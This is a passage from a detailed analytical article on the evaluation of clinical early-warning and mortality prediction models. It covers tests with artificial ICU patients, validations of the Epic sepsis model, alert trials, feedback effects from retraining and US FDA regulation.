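| Temperature (°C) | up to 35, or 39 and over | 23% | 46.2% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Systolic pressure | up to 90, or 180 and over | 25% | 25.4% | 35.2% | 30.0% |
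| Diastolic pressure | up to 60, or 120 and over | 24% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Oxygen saturation | below 90% | 11% | 38.6% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | up to 54, or 250 and over | about 33% | 33.6% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Average | | about 21.5% | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |

The channel-wise LSTM flagged only about 1% of the dangerous cases, averaged over the six vital signs, compared with about 19% for logistic regression and 20% for the other LSTM. These figures assume that the models never flagged a harmless value. The channel-wise LSTM had a higher AUROC than the other LSTM in the 2019 benchmark, so ranking real patients better did not lead to a better response to a single abnormal value.

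Pias and colleagues also examined the 16 units of the LSTM's last recurrent layer. These changed sharply when temperature fell from 36 to 34 °C or breathing rate passed about 40 breaths a minute, but most hardly changed with glucose or diastolic pressure. The network apparently made little use of those two measurements.

### Six at once, and the limits of a straight line

With six dangerous vital signs, every case should trigger an alert, so the scores are simply the shares flagged.

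| Model | All six high | All six low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.15% | 12.3% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 22.5% | 68.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 40.1% | 98.4% | 69.3% |

The channel-wise LSTM goes from last place to first. Logistic regression does badly on the high cases, generally predicting a lower risk for them than for the unaltered survivor.

Much of this happens because logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so a rise in one input always moves the risk in the same direction. Suppose each extra breath per minute adds 0.1 to the total. Going from 16 breaths to 40 adds 2.4, which multiplies the odds of death by 11. Going from 16 to 6 subtracts 1, which cuts the odds to 37% of their former value, so the model rates a patient who has almost stopped breathing as safer than a healthy one.

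The benchmark's logistic regression has separate inputs for the minimum and maximum of each variable, which could help with a real patient whose blood pressure swings between extremes. But the artificial patients' values hover around one level, so their minimum, mean and maximum rise and fall together, and the weighted sum still changes in a straight line. When six values rise at once, their effects add up, and 13 of the model's 17 variables have negative weights, including a strong one for temperature.

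A researcher can easily fix this fault by adding an input for the distance from normal, or by giving each range of values its own column, as FIDDLE does. Tang and colleagues' logistic regression could therefore assign a high risk to both very low and very high values. The neural networks can represent this pattern without such changes, so their failures need another explanation.

### Coma scores and the missing 66%

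The Glasgow Coma Scale grades eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. Lower scores are worse, and a total of 8 or less means severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 0.01 risk of death for a patient who opens their eyes and converses normally but makes no movement (a total of 10). When the movement score improved from 1 to 3, the predicted risk rose to 0.58. The same model predicted a near-zero risk for 15 severe cases. The ordinary LSTM gave one patient with a total of 7 a much higher chance of survival than another with a total of 9.

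Logistic regression gave sensible predictions here, with a risk of at least 0.3 for every severe case and a low risk for every mild one. It could do so because a coma score is dangerous at only one end of its range.

Some of the strange results may come from sedation. Patients on a ventilator after heart surgery often score very low for a day and then recover, so a network could learn that the lowest scores are less worrying than slightly higher ones. Some of the combinations are also hard to imagine in a real patient. In the severe case that the LSTM underrated, the patient holds an oriented conversation but doesn't open their eyes or move, even in response to pain.

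The paper's most quoted result is that the models "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries", but it does not show how the team calculated this. The most likely source is a row in the dissertation's results, which gives accuracy on the coma-scale cases as 33.33% for each of the two LSTM neural networks and 100% for logistic regression. The LSTMs therefore missed 66.67% of these cases, and "injury" is the paper's word for them. If this is the source, the figure excludes logistic regression and covers only 970 of the 177,507 cases.

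Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration* instead applied the 66% to cases with "critically abnormal vital signs". None of the vital-sign tests gave that figure directly, although the three models' average error on single vital signs was close, at 67%.

### Patients who get worse over two days

Gradient ascent produced nine patients with one worsening vital sign and three with three worsening together.

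| Cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign worsening (9) | 2 flagged | 5 flagged | 4 flagged |
| Three worsening (3) | 2 flagged | 3 flagged | 0 flagged |

Together, the three models gave 16 correct alerts out of a possible 36, the 44% that Pias and colleagues report. The dissertation repeats the 44% in its text, but its results table gives 83% for the LSTM, 67% for the channel-wise LSTM and 33% for logistic regression. Only the logistic regression figure matches the counts of correct alerts.

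We can conclude little from the LSTM's result anyway. The team trained three copies of the network, and in each of the nine single-variable cases one copy predicts a risk of 0.22 or 0.23, right at the alert threshold. The program seems to have stopped as soon as that copy reached the threshold, so whether the LSTM counts as detecting the case depends mostly on rounding and on the other two copies.

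Gradient ascent is also a poor way to find blind spots, because it changes the readings the network already responds to. If an LSTM's output doesn't depend on glucose, the program won't change glucose. The method is better at showing what a network relies on.

### Other models and extra training on deaths

A transformer, a network that can compare any hour of the stay directly with any other, responded more to deterioration than the LSTM did, though the two were similarly accurate on real patients. Its predicted risk of death rose when systolic pressure was high and, weakly, when it was low. It reacted late to fast breathing and missed very slow breathing and high temperature. The version trained on eICU gave erratic predictions.

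Among the tree-based models, the random forest responded well to most vital signs, with fast breathing as the main exception. Two kinds of boosted trees hardly responded. The type of model therefore matters, but no model tested detected every danger.

Deaths make up only 13% of the benchmark, so the team also tried to correct the imbalance. Two methods, SMOTE and AdaSyn, create artificial records of deaths by blending those of similar patients who died, until deaths are about as common as survivals. A third method gives errors on deaths more weight during training. None of the three helped consistently. With SMOTE, the LSTM predicted a low risk of death for patients with very high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures.

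SMOTE failed partly because it blends existing patients. A blend of two patients with systolic pressures of 85 and 95 has a pressure between the two, so the method adds deaths to the training data without adding more extreme values. SMOTE also lowered the LSTM's AUPR on real patients in the validation set, from 0.56–0.57 to 0.37–0.41.

### What the records teach about extreme values

Pias and colleagues point out that most training values lie near the middle of their range, and that any single vital sign looks much the same in patients who died as in those who survived (the dissertation gives the averages).

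| Variable | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure | 120.8 | 116.9 |
| Breathing rate | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| Glucose | 140.7 | 146.8 |
| Temperature | 36.95 | 36.88 |
| Coma score, total | 12.3 | 9.2 |

Only the coma score differs much between patients who died and those who survived, which fits how well logistic regression performed on it. Patients who died even breathed slightly more slowly on average than survivors.

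Treatment is a likely reason, although the paper does not discuss it. Suppose 100 patients have dangerously low blood pressure and 80 would die without treatment. Staff give fluids and norepinephrine, the pressure recovers within hours, and 20 die. In the records, that low pressure then carries a 20% risk of death, not far above the 13% for the whole benchmark. A model that learns this is accurate for treated patients, but its prediction stays below the 0.22 threshold. The benchmark's 17 variables include no drugs, so the model cannot learn what the risk would have been without the drugs.

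The artificial patient, by contrast, has very low blood pressure for 48 hours while nobody intervenes. ICU records contain almost no such patients.

An artificial emergency also lacks the extra checks and blood tests that a real one would prompt. In a further test of measurement timing, Pike kept the number of measurements fixed and compared readings spread over the 48 hours with readings selected at random. The spread-out readings gave more accurate risk estimates, and the gain was about six times as large for the model that used timing as for the one that did not. A model may therefore react less to an alarming value when the checks and tests that usually accompany it are missing.

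### Are the labels right?

A low predicted risk counts as an error in these tests because a rule labels the patient as a death. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the team labelled the other 177,489 using published ranges for vital signs. The table gives the doctors' estimates of the risk of death for four of the 18 cases, alongside the LSTM's predictions.

| Artificial patient | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | LSTM |
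|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure 52/48, glucose 22, heart rate 21, oxygen saturation 34% | 75% | 95% | 8% |
| Pressure 61/32, glucose 35, heart rate 48, oxygen saturation 26% | 85% | 90% | 61% |
| Pressure 223/153, glucose 253, heart rate 117, oxygen saturation 68% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Temperature falling, other signs normal | 40% | 30% | 18% |

The LSTM clearly failed when it predicted an 8% risk of death for a patient so close to dying, regardless of how reliable the labels are. The last patient is harder to judge because both doctors expected survival but the label is death. An alert would still be reasonable, because even a 30% risk is above the threshold.

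Many of the rule-based labels are less defensible. The rules label a patient with a breathing rate of 24 as a death, though the average survivor in the benchmark has a rate of 21. They do the same for a diastolic pressure of 60 or less, though the average survivor's is 61.6. Three of the five healthy survivors used to build the cases had average diastolic pressures of 55 to 56, so the rule would have labelled them as deaths even before their records were changed.

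Other cases are physically impossible. The single-variable test raises diastolic pressure as high as 250 but leaves systolic pressure at the survivor's own level, which averaged between 106 and 122. Diastolic pressure is the lowest pressure in each heartbeat and cannot exceed systolic pressure, which is the highest. About half of the diastolic cases break this rule, so a model's failure to flag them does not show how it would perform on real patients.

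A more basic objection applies even to realistic cases with correct ranges. The models predict death in hospital under ordinary care, and a dangerous reading often does not lead to death. A patient with a glucose of 30 needs sugar within minutes, and will usually survive if a nurse gives it. A low predicted risk of death can be accurate for this patient, but an alarm that relied on it would not alert the nurse. The tests are therefore better evidence against using mortality models as general alarms than against the accuracy of their predictions.

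The large number of cases also gives a false impression of precision. All but 12 come from five survivors, with six vital signs altered to create 25,390 versions of each. These cases show in detail how the models behave for patients similar to those five, but the models might respond differently to the same change in someone older or chronically ill.

### The team's answer and a follow-up

Pias and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how unusual their cases are. It is roughly how far values must move, on average, to turn one set of data into another. The six-variable cases are 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for the ordinary test set. Because of this distance, the team calls the poor results "somewhat expected", but still unacceptable for clinical use because a patient like this could turn up. That argument is fair for low glucose or slow breathing, but not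 for the impossible blood pressures.

Distance from the training data does not fully explain how well models classify artificial cases. The team ran similar tests on models of breast cancer survival, which correctly classified 90 to 99% of cases with three severe features. The paper suggests that these cases were easier partly because their distance from the training data was only 9.8. But the ordinary cancer test set had a distance of 2.1, so the artificial cases were nearly five times as far away as normal patients, compared with less than three times in the ICU data.

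According to Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), most of the models "cannot recognize critical health events". The team proposes adding medical knowledge. Simple rules could catch patients with obviously dangerous readings before the model scores the rest, or a separate program could pick out patients unlike those in the training data. But rules for values that change over time take a lot of work to write, and a strict filter would send staff too many patients to check.

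In the dissertation, Pias penalized the mortality model during training whenever its predictions conflicted with medical rules. This raised recall by 27% for very high glucose, and the new models detected 94 to 99% of patients with severely abnormal glucose. Pias reports that accuracy on ordinary patients did not fall. In a separate test on sepsis, combining a model with a decision tree of medical rules raised accuracy by 4%.

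The glucose result shows that a network can learn a rule it would not pick up from patient records. It is weak evidence that the network would improve care, because both the training and the test were based on rules about dangerous glucose. A hospital that only wants an alert when glucose passes a fixed limit can program that limit directly.

### Equal scores, different patients

Comparing copies of one model, like testing it on artificial patients, can reveal problems that an overall score hides. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 copies of one LSTM-based network to predict death in MIMIC-III. The copies had the same design, settings and training patients, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights.

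| Measure on the test set | Average of 200 copies | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.003 |
| AUPR | 0.389 | 0.006 |
| Calibration error | 0.016 | 0.004 |

By these measures a hospital could pick almost any copy, but the copies' predicted risks differed widely for some patients. In the most extreme case, the highest and lowest predictions were 57.5 percentage points apart.

Equal scores can hide this because errors on different patients cancel out. Suppose two patients die. One copy gives them risks of 60% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 60%. If the copies agree on everyone else, they have identical AUROCs. At a threshold of 30%, each misses the patient the other flags.

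Dusenberry and colleagues checked whether the disagreement would change decisions. They gave each copy of the model its own threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. The copies agreed on whether to predict death for some patients but not for others. For the patients they disagreed on, an alert would depend on the random seed used in training.

Predictions varied more for patients who died than for survivors, and more for older patients. Copies with a higher AUPR for men tended to have a lower one for women (a correlation of −0.44), a trade-off that an overall score would not show.

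The artificial patients show the same effect on a small scale. For one patient with falling systolic pressure, the three copies of the LSTM trained by Pias and colleagues predicted risks of 0.14, 0.22 and 0.06.

Averaging the 200 copies' predictions gives a more stable result, but it raises the AUROC only to 0.864 and does not show how much the predictions differed. An average risk of 30% could mean that every copy predicted 30%, or that some predicted 5% and others 60%. A doctor might want to treat those patients differently. Running 200 networks also takes a lot of computation. Dusenberry and colleagues found that a single network could give a similar estimate of the uncertainty if it learned a range of plausible values, instead of one fixed value, for the weights that encode its inputs. Its AUROC was 0.861.

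Another option is to raise an alert if any copy predicts a high risk. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* tested this outside intensive care, using the highest of five predictions for each patient. Sensitivity rose above 90% for all three types of network, but there were about three false alerts for every true one. The networks often missed different patients, but all of them missed one patient whose laboratory values did not clearly reflect the deterioration.

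## Warning models run on live patients

Almost every score so far comes from records of patients whose stays were already over. In a prospective study, researchers fix the model and then score it on patients who arrive later. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, did this at two hospitals in San Diego. Their model predicts every hour whether an ICU patient will be put on invasive ventilation within 24 hours, and they compared it with physicians who made the same prediction.

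### Respiratory failure in San Diego

Lu and Nemati developed the model on 17,167 ICU stays and tested it retrospectively on another 4,292, all from 2016 to 2023. The prospective part ran in two medical ICUs from October 2024 to May 2025 and produced 247 physician assessments, 14 of them for patients who then needed a ventilator.

The team excluded stays of less than five hours, patients who were on a ventilator before they reached the ICU, and patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. It also dropped data from within 24 hours of surgery, so a patient who returns from a planned operation on a ventilator does not count as a case of respiratory failure. These rules address two faults in the MIMIC-III tasks' ventilation labels. The surgery rule is harder to apply at the bedside, because nobody knows hours ahead that a patient will need an emergency operation.

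The event is the first moment when the record shows both a PEEP setting and an inspired oxygen fraction. An alert is true if the event occurs within the next 24 hours and false otherwise. If a patient goes onto a ventilator at hour 70, an alert at hour 50 is true and a low score at hour 50 is a miss. An alert at hour 30 is false, even though the patient later goes onto a ventilator. No minimum time is required between alert and event, so an alert at hour 69 counts as much as one at hour 47. Lu and Nemati call this an evaluation per stay, but they define these terms for single predictions and do not explain how they combined predictions from different hours.

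Their starting point was Vent.io, an earlier model from the same group that reads only the patient's record. They added a second network that turns the latest chest X-ray into a list of numbers. A gate then mixes the two sources:

combined = (1 − g) × record + g × X-ray

For each prediction, the model computes a weight g, between 0 and 1, from the record and the X-ray. When g is 0.1, the prediction depends almost entirely on the record, and when g is 0.7, mostly on the X-ray. Lu and Nemati tried two ready-made image networks, REMEDIS and MedInsight.

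| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | – | 21.4% | 96.1% | 25.0% |
| Vent.io, record only | 0.752 | 73.9% | 36.8% | 13.9% |
| Record and X-ray, REMEDIS | 0.860 | 39.1% | 83.1% | 24.3% |
| Record and X-ray, MedInsight | 0.858 | 30.4% | 91.0% | 31.8% |

The physicians predicted ventilation in 12 cases and were right in three, so they missed 11 of the 14 patients. Their median confidence was 8 out of 10.

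The table does not support the paper's conclusion that the X-ray models were substantially more sensitive than the physicians. Sensitivities of 73.9%, 39.1% and 30.4% are impossible with 14 patients, but they match 17, 9 and 7 patients out of 23. The other columns fit a total of about 189 cases, 12% of them positive. So the models and the physicians do not seem to have been judged on the same cases. The physicians' result, 3 out of 14, also comes from a very small sample, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 51%, which includes the sensitivities of both X-ray models.

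### Whether the X-rays helped

On those reconstructed counts, Vent.io raised 17 true alerts and 105 false ones. Adding X-rays with REMEDIS cut the false alerts to 28, but also cut the true ones to 9. With MedInsight, there were 7 true alerts and 15 false ones.

Much of this difference comes from the thresholds. Lu and Nemati had used earlier patients to set each threshold so that the model would catch about 60% of cases. On the new patients the three models caught 74%, 39% and 30%, so a unit using one of them could have caught only half the share of cases it expected.

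AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by about 0.11. With 23 positive cases, that is equivalent to moving two or three patients from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The retrospective test is stronger evidence because it is much larger. In that test, AUROC was 0.757 for the record alone, 0.711 for the X-ray alone and 0.833 for the gated combination. An older way of combining the two reached only 0.776, so the benefit depended heavily on the gate.

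X-rays therefore probably add information, though perhaps less than these figures suggest, because the baseline was unusually weak. *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Vent.io had an AUROC of 0.908 when it ran in the same hospital system for a month in January 2024, with 276 ICU stays and 16 ventilated patients. Lu and Nemati included only patients with a recent X-ray, who may be harder to tell apart because doctors order X-rays when they are worried about a patient's lungs. Neither paper reports how the model would perform in a working unit, where only some patients have X-rays.

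X-rays may be more useful once the lungs have failed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021), in *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, trained models to identify the cause of respiratory failure as pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. Knowing the cause helps staff choose a treatment, which a warning alone does not. Physicians labelled the causes for 1,618 patients in Michigan after reading their whole charts. The average AUROC was 0.82 with both sources, 0.78 with X-rays alone and 0.77 with records alone.

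### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have far more experience with sepsis alerts than with respiratory ones. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model, a logistic regression, gave every patient a score from 0 to 100.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a score of 6 or more, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. It therefore identified 33% of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

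Staff using Epic's model would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which leads to more false positives. Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, as the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute pointed out, while the Michigan team used public-health and Medicare criteria.

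Epic has since replaced the model that produced these results. The second version, from 2022, uses boosted trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems just after each had switched to the second version. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

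| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | PPV | Median notice before sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But reaching the same sensitivity required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse in the two health systems that each consisted of a single specialist centre.

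Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the model in nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing the scores to staff. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. The model can reach a high AUROC in an emergency department by separating patients with pneumonia from those with sprained ankles, but patients are harder to tell apart in an ICU, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings.

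Estimates of the alert burden also change when researchers count predictions instead of patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston to test the version without local training.

| Unit of counting | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
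|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The per-patient analysis uses each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. The per-prediction analysis includes those false alarms. It also averages the AUROC hour by hour, so a model can't raise its result by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common. This may be one reason why Wong, Currey and colleagues found much higher values, 0.75 to 0.85, for single predictions with a 12-hour horizon. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced the system for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

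### Predictions made before staff act

A model can also do well by detecting signs that staff have already recognised the illness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this for the first Epic model, using 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan from 2018 to 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, and in 85% of those, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

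The team took each patient's highest score and moved the cut-off earlier in two steps.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the patients for whom an alert would tell doctors something new, and the model ranked those patients no better than chance. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor's prescription could raise the score that was supposed to prompt it. Stopping the evaluation at the first blood culture lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while stopping at the first order for fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so the order itself is a clue that the patient has one.

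Such clues explain only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves less information, with a median of 22 orders on file instead of 79. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. By that comparison, roughly 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall would have happened anyway, and the remaining 0.06 came from losing the clues to what staff were doing.

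The second Epic model loses less accuracy with an earlier cut-off. When Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first sign that staff had recognised sepsis, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Alerts that caught a case came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues found almost no loss when they set the cut-off at blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they set it at the first lactate order.

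Any label based on treatment inherently has this problem. A sepsis criterion can be met before or after staff respond, but the MIMIC-III tasks for respiratory failure and shock define the event as the staff's response. Every prediction made between the decision to treat and the recorded treatment therefore counts as an early warning, although the staff already know. METRE's six-hour gap removes many of these predictions, but the gap is the same for a patient who deteriorated in ten minutes and one whom staff had watched all day.

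Kamran's check could be adapted to these tasks. Researchers would list the orders that suggest concern about breathing, such as high-flow oxygen, a sedative or an unscheduled blood gas, and score only the predictions made before the first such order. None of the MIMIC-III studies of respiratory failure or shock covered above did this. Some of their AUROCs of around 0.8 would presumably fall, but nobody can say by how much without running the check.

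Labels that rest on formal criteria can be late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard research definition of sepsis. A model that predicts that label five hours ahead would still give its warning two hours after the average time at which these clinicians would have started treatment.

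### Trials of alerts

The best evidence that alerts can save lives comes from ordinary wards. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a warning system that 19 Californian hospitals introduced one after another. They compared patients who crossed the alert threshold after the system went live with similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system, after adjustment. The hospitals did not adopt it in random order. Nurses at a remote centre also reviewed each alert and called the hospital's emergency team if they agreed with it, so the study tested the model and the nurses together.

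In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to a warning score or usual care and followed about 60,000 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the score, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were more frequent, as one would expect if staff were acting sooner. Their model is unusual because it uses nurses' charting patterns, such as whether they check a patient more often than the routine requires. In the MIMIC-III benchmarks, such patterns looked like a shortcut that gave staff no new information. This trial suggests that passing a nurse's worry on to the rest of the team can still help.

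For sepsis, much of the evidence comes from emergency departments. *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomised patients in one Ohio emergency department. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with alerts to doctors and pharmacists, and 3.0 hours without them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compares two San Diego emergency departments before and after they introduced the COMPOSER model. The share of patients with sepsis who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower afterwards, though other changes in those departments over the same period could have contributed.

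A much-cited study of another system, TREWS, makes a weaker comparison. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. All of these patients had alerts, so the study does not compare care with and without the system. Clinicians may also respond faster on quieter shifts or to more obvious cases.

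There is much less evidence from intensive care itself. In *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm*, Shimabukuro, Barton and colleagues (2017) randomised 142 ICU patients in San Francisco. Of those whose staff received the alerts, 9% died in hospital, compared with 21% of the others. The effect is very large, but it is based on only 22 deaths, and a larger trial is unlikely to find one of the same size.

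Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first Epic model did not speed up antibiotics. Epic, however, has pointed to a hospital group in South Carolina where its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. None of the trials above tested a warning of respiratory failure or of the first use of a vasopressor in an ICU, the events that the MIMIC-III tasks define.

### How a successful alert spoils the next model

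Useful alerts change patients' outcomes, and retrained models learn from those outcomes. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of fast breathing and falling blood pressure, and 40 of them would die under ordinary care. The model gives them a risk of 40%, staff respond to the alerts, and only 24 die. A year later the hospital retrains the model on recent records, in which 24 of 100 such patients died, so the new model gives a risk of 24%. If the alert threshold is 30%, alerts for these patients stop, their care goes back to what it was, and deaths rise to 40 in 100 again.

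Ordinary treatment already hides danger in the MIMIC-III records, and an alert system adds to the effect each time it works.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), simulated the process on 130,000 ICU admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the source of MIMIC-III's data. They varied how often staff followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and held sensitivity at 90%.

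| What the hospital does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | It loses 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then trains a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| Uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28% |

If the mortality model's specificity started at 70%, one retraining would lower it to between 64% and 43%. False alerts would rise from 300 per 1,000 survivors to between about 360 and 570.

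The second row shows that using one model can damage another. Kidney injury often comes before death, so an alert that prevents the injury also prevents some deaths. Whoever later trains the mortality model may not know that the kidney-injury model affected those outcomes. In the third row, staff act on one prediction, which changes the condition of the patient that the other prediction describes.

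The size of these losses depends on assumptions about staff and treatments that no hospital can confirm in advance, and the simulation covered only simple yes-or-no models. Leaving a model unchanged is not safe either. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because its mix of patients had changed so much. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating that worked in every case. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* (University of Michigan), Vaid recommends that hospitals track every patient whose care a prediction has influenced, so that researchers can leave those patients out of the training data or adjust for the alert.

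Treatment-based labels can also distort results in the opposite direction. If an alert for respiratory failure makes a doctor intubate sooner, or intubate a patient who would have recovered without it, the record shows ventilation and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues had a similar problem because their definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt staff to order both. They found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, which makes a large effect unlikely. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model.

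### What US regulators require

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a warning model depends on what data the model uses and how it presents its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision software is exempt from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from a monitoring device. It must work with medical information about a patient, and it must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

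Lu and Nemati's X-ray model would fail the condition on images, as would a model that reads monitor waveforms. A model that uses only the chart might qualify, but the last condition is hard for a neural network with hundreds of inputs to meet, especially if the patient may need a breathing tube within the hour.

Companies need the FDA's permission to sell software that counts as a medical device. In 2021 the agency cleared CLEWICU, which predicts haemodynamic instability (a dangerous failure of blood pressure or circulation) in adult ICU patients. The clearance route, known as 510(k), requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not require a trial showing that fewer patients die. The FDA has also authorised a tool for predicting sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially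 Available?* (2024) describes an observational study of that tool.

The FDA also recommends that makers plan for later changes in a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how they may modify the software, how they will carry out each change and how they will check its effect. Lam and colleagues wrote such a plan for Vent.io. They monitor its AUROC over rolling one-month periods, and if it falls below 0.85, they retrain the model on data from the previous four months. To simulate a move to a new hospital, they ran Vent.io on MIMIC-IV patients from Boston. The AUROC was 0.73, so they retrained the model, which raised it to 0.873. A quarter of the Boston training data was enough to bring it above 0.85.

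The plan worked in that test because nobody in Boston had seen an alert from Vent.io. In a unit that acts on its alerts, the AUROC could instead fall because staff prevent the predicted outcomes. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 24 of whom would need a ventilator, and staff prevent 6 of those cases with high-flow oxygen. The records then show 18 true alerts instead of 24, and the 6 patients whom the model helped most count as false alarms. If enough such cases pull the AUROC below 0.85, the plan calls for retraining the model on these same records.
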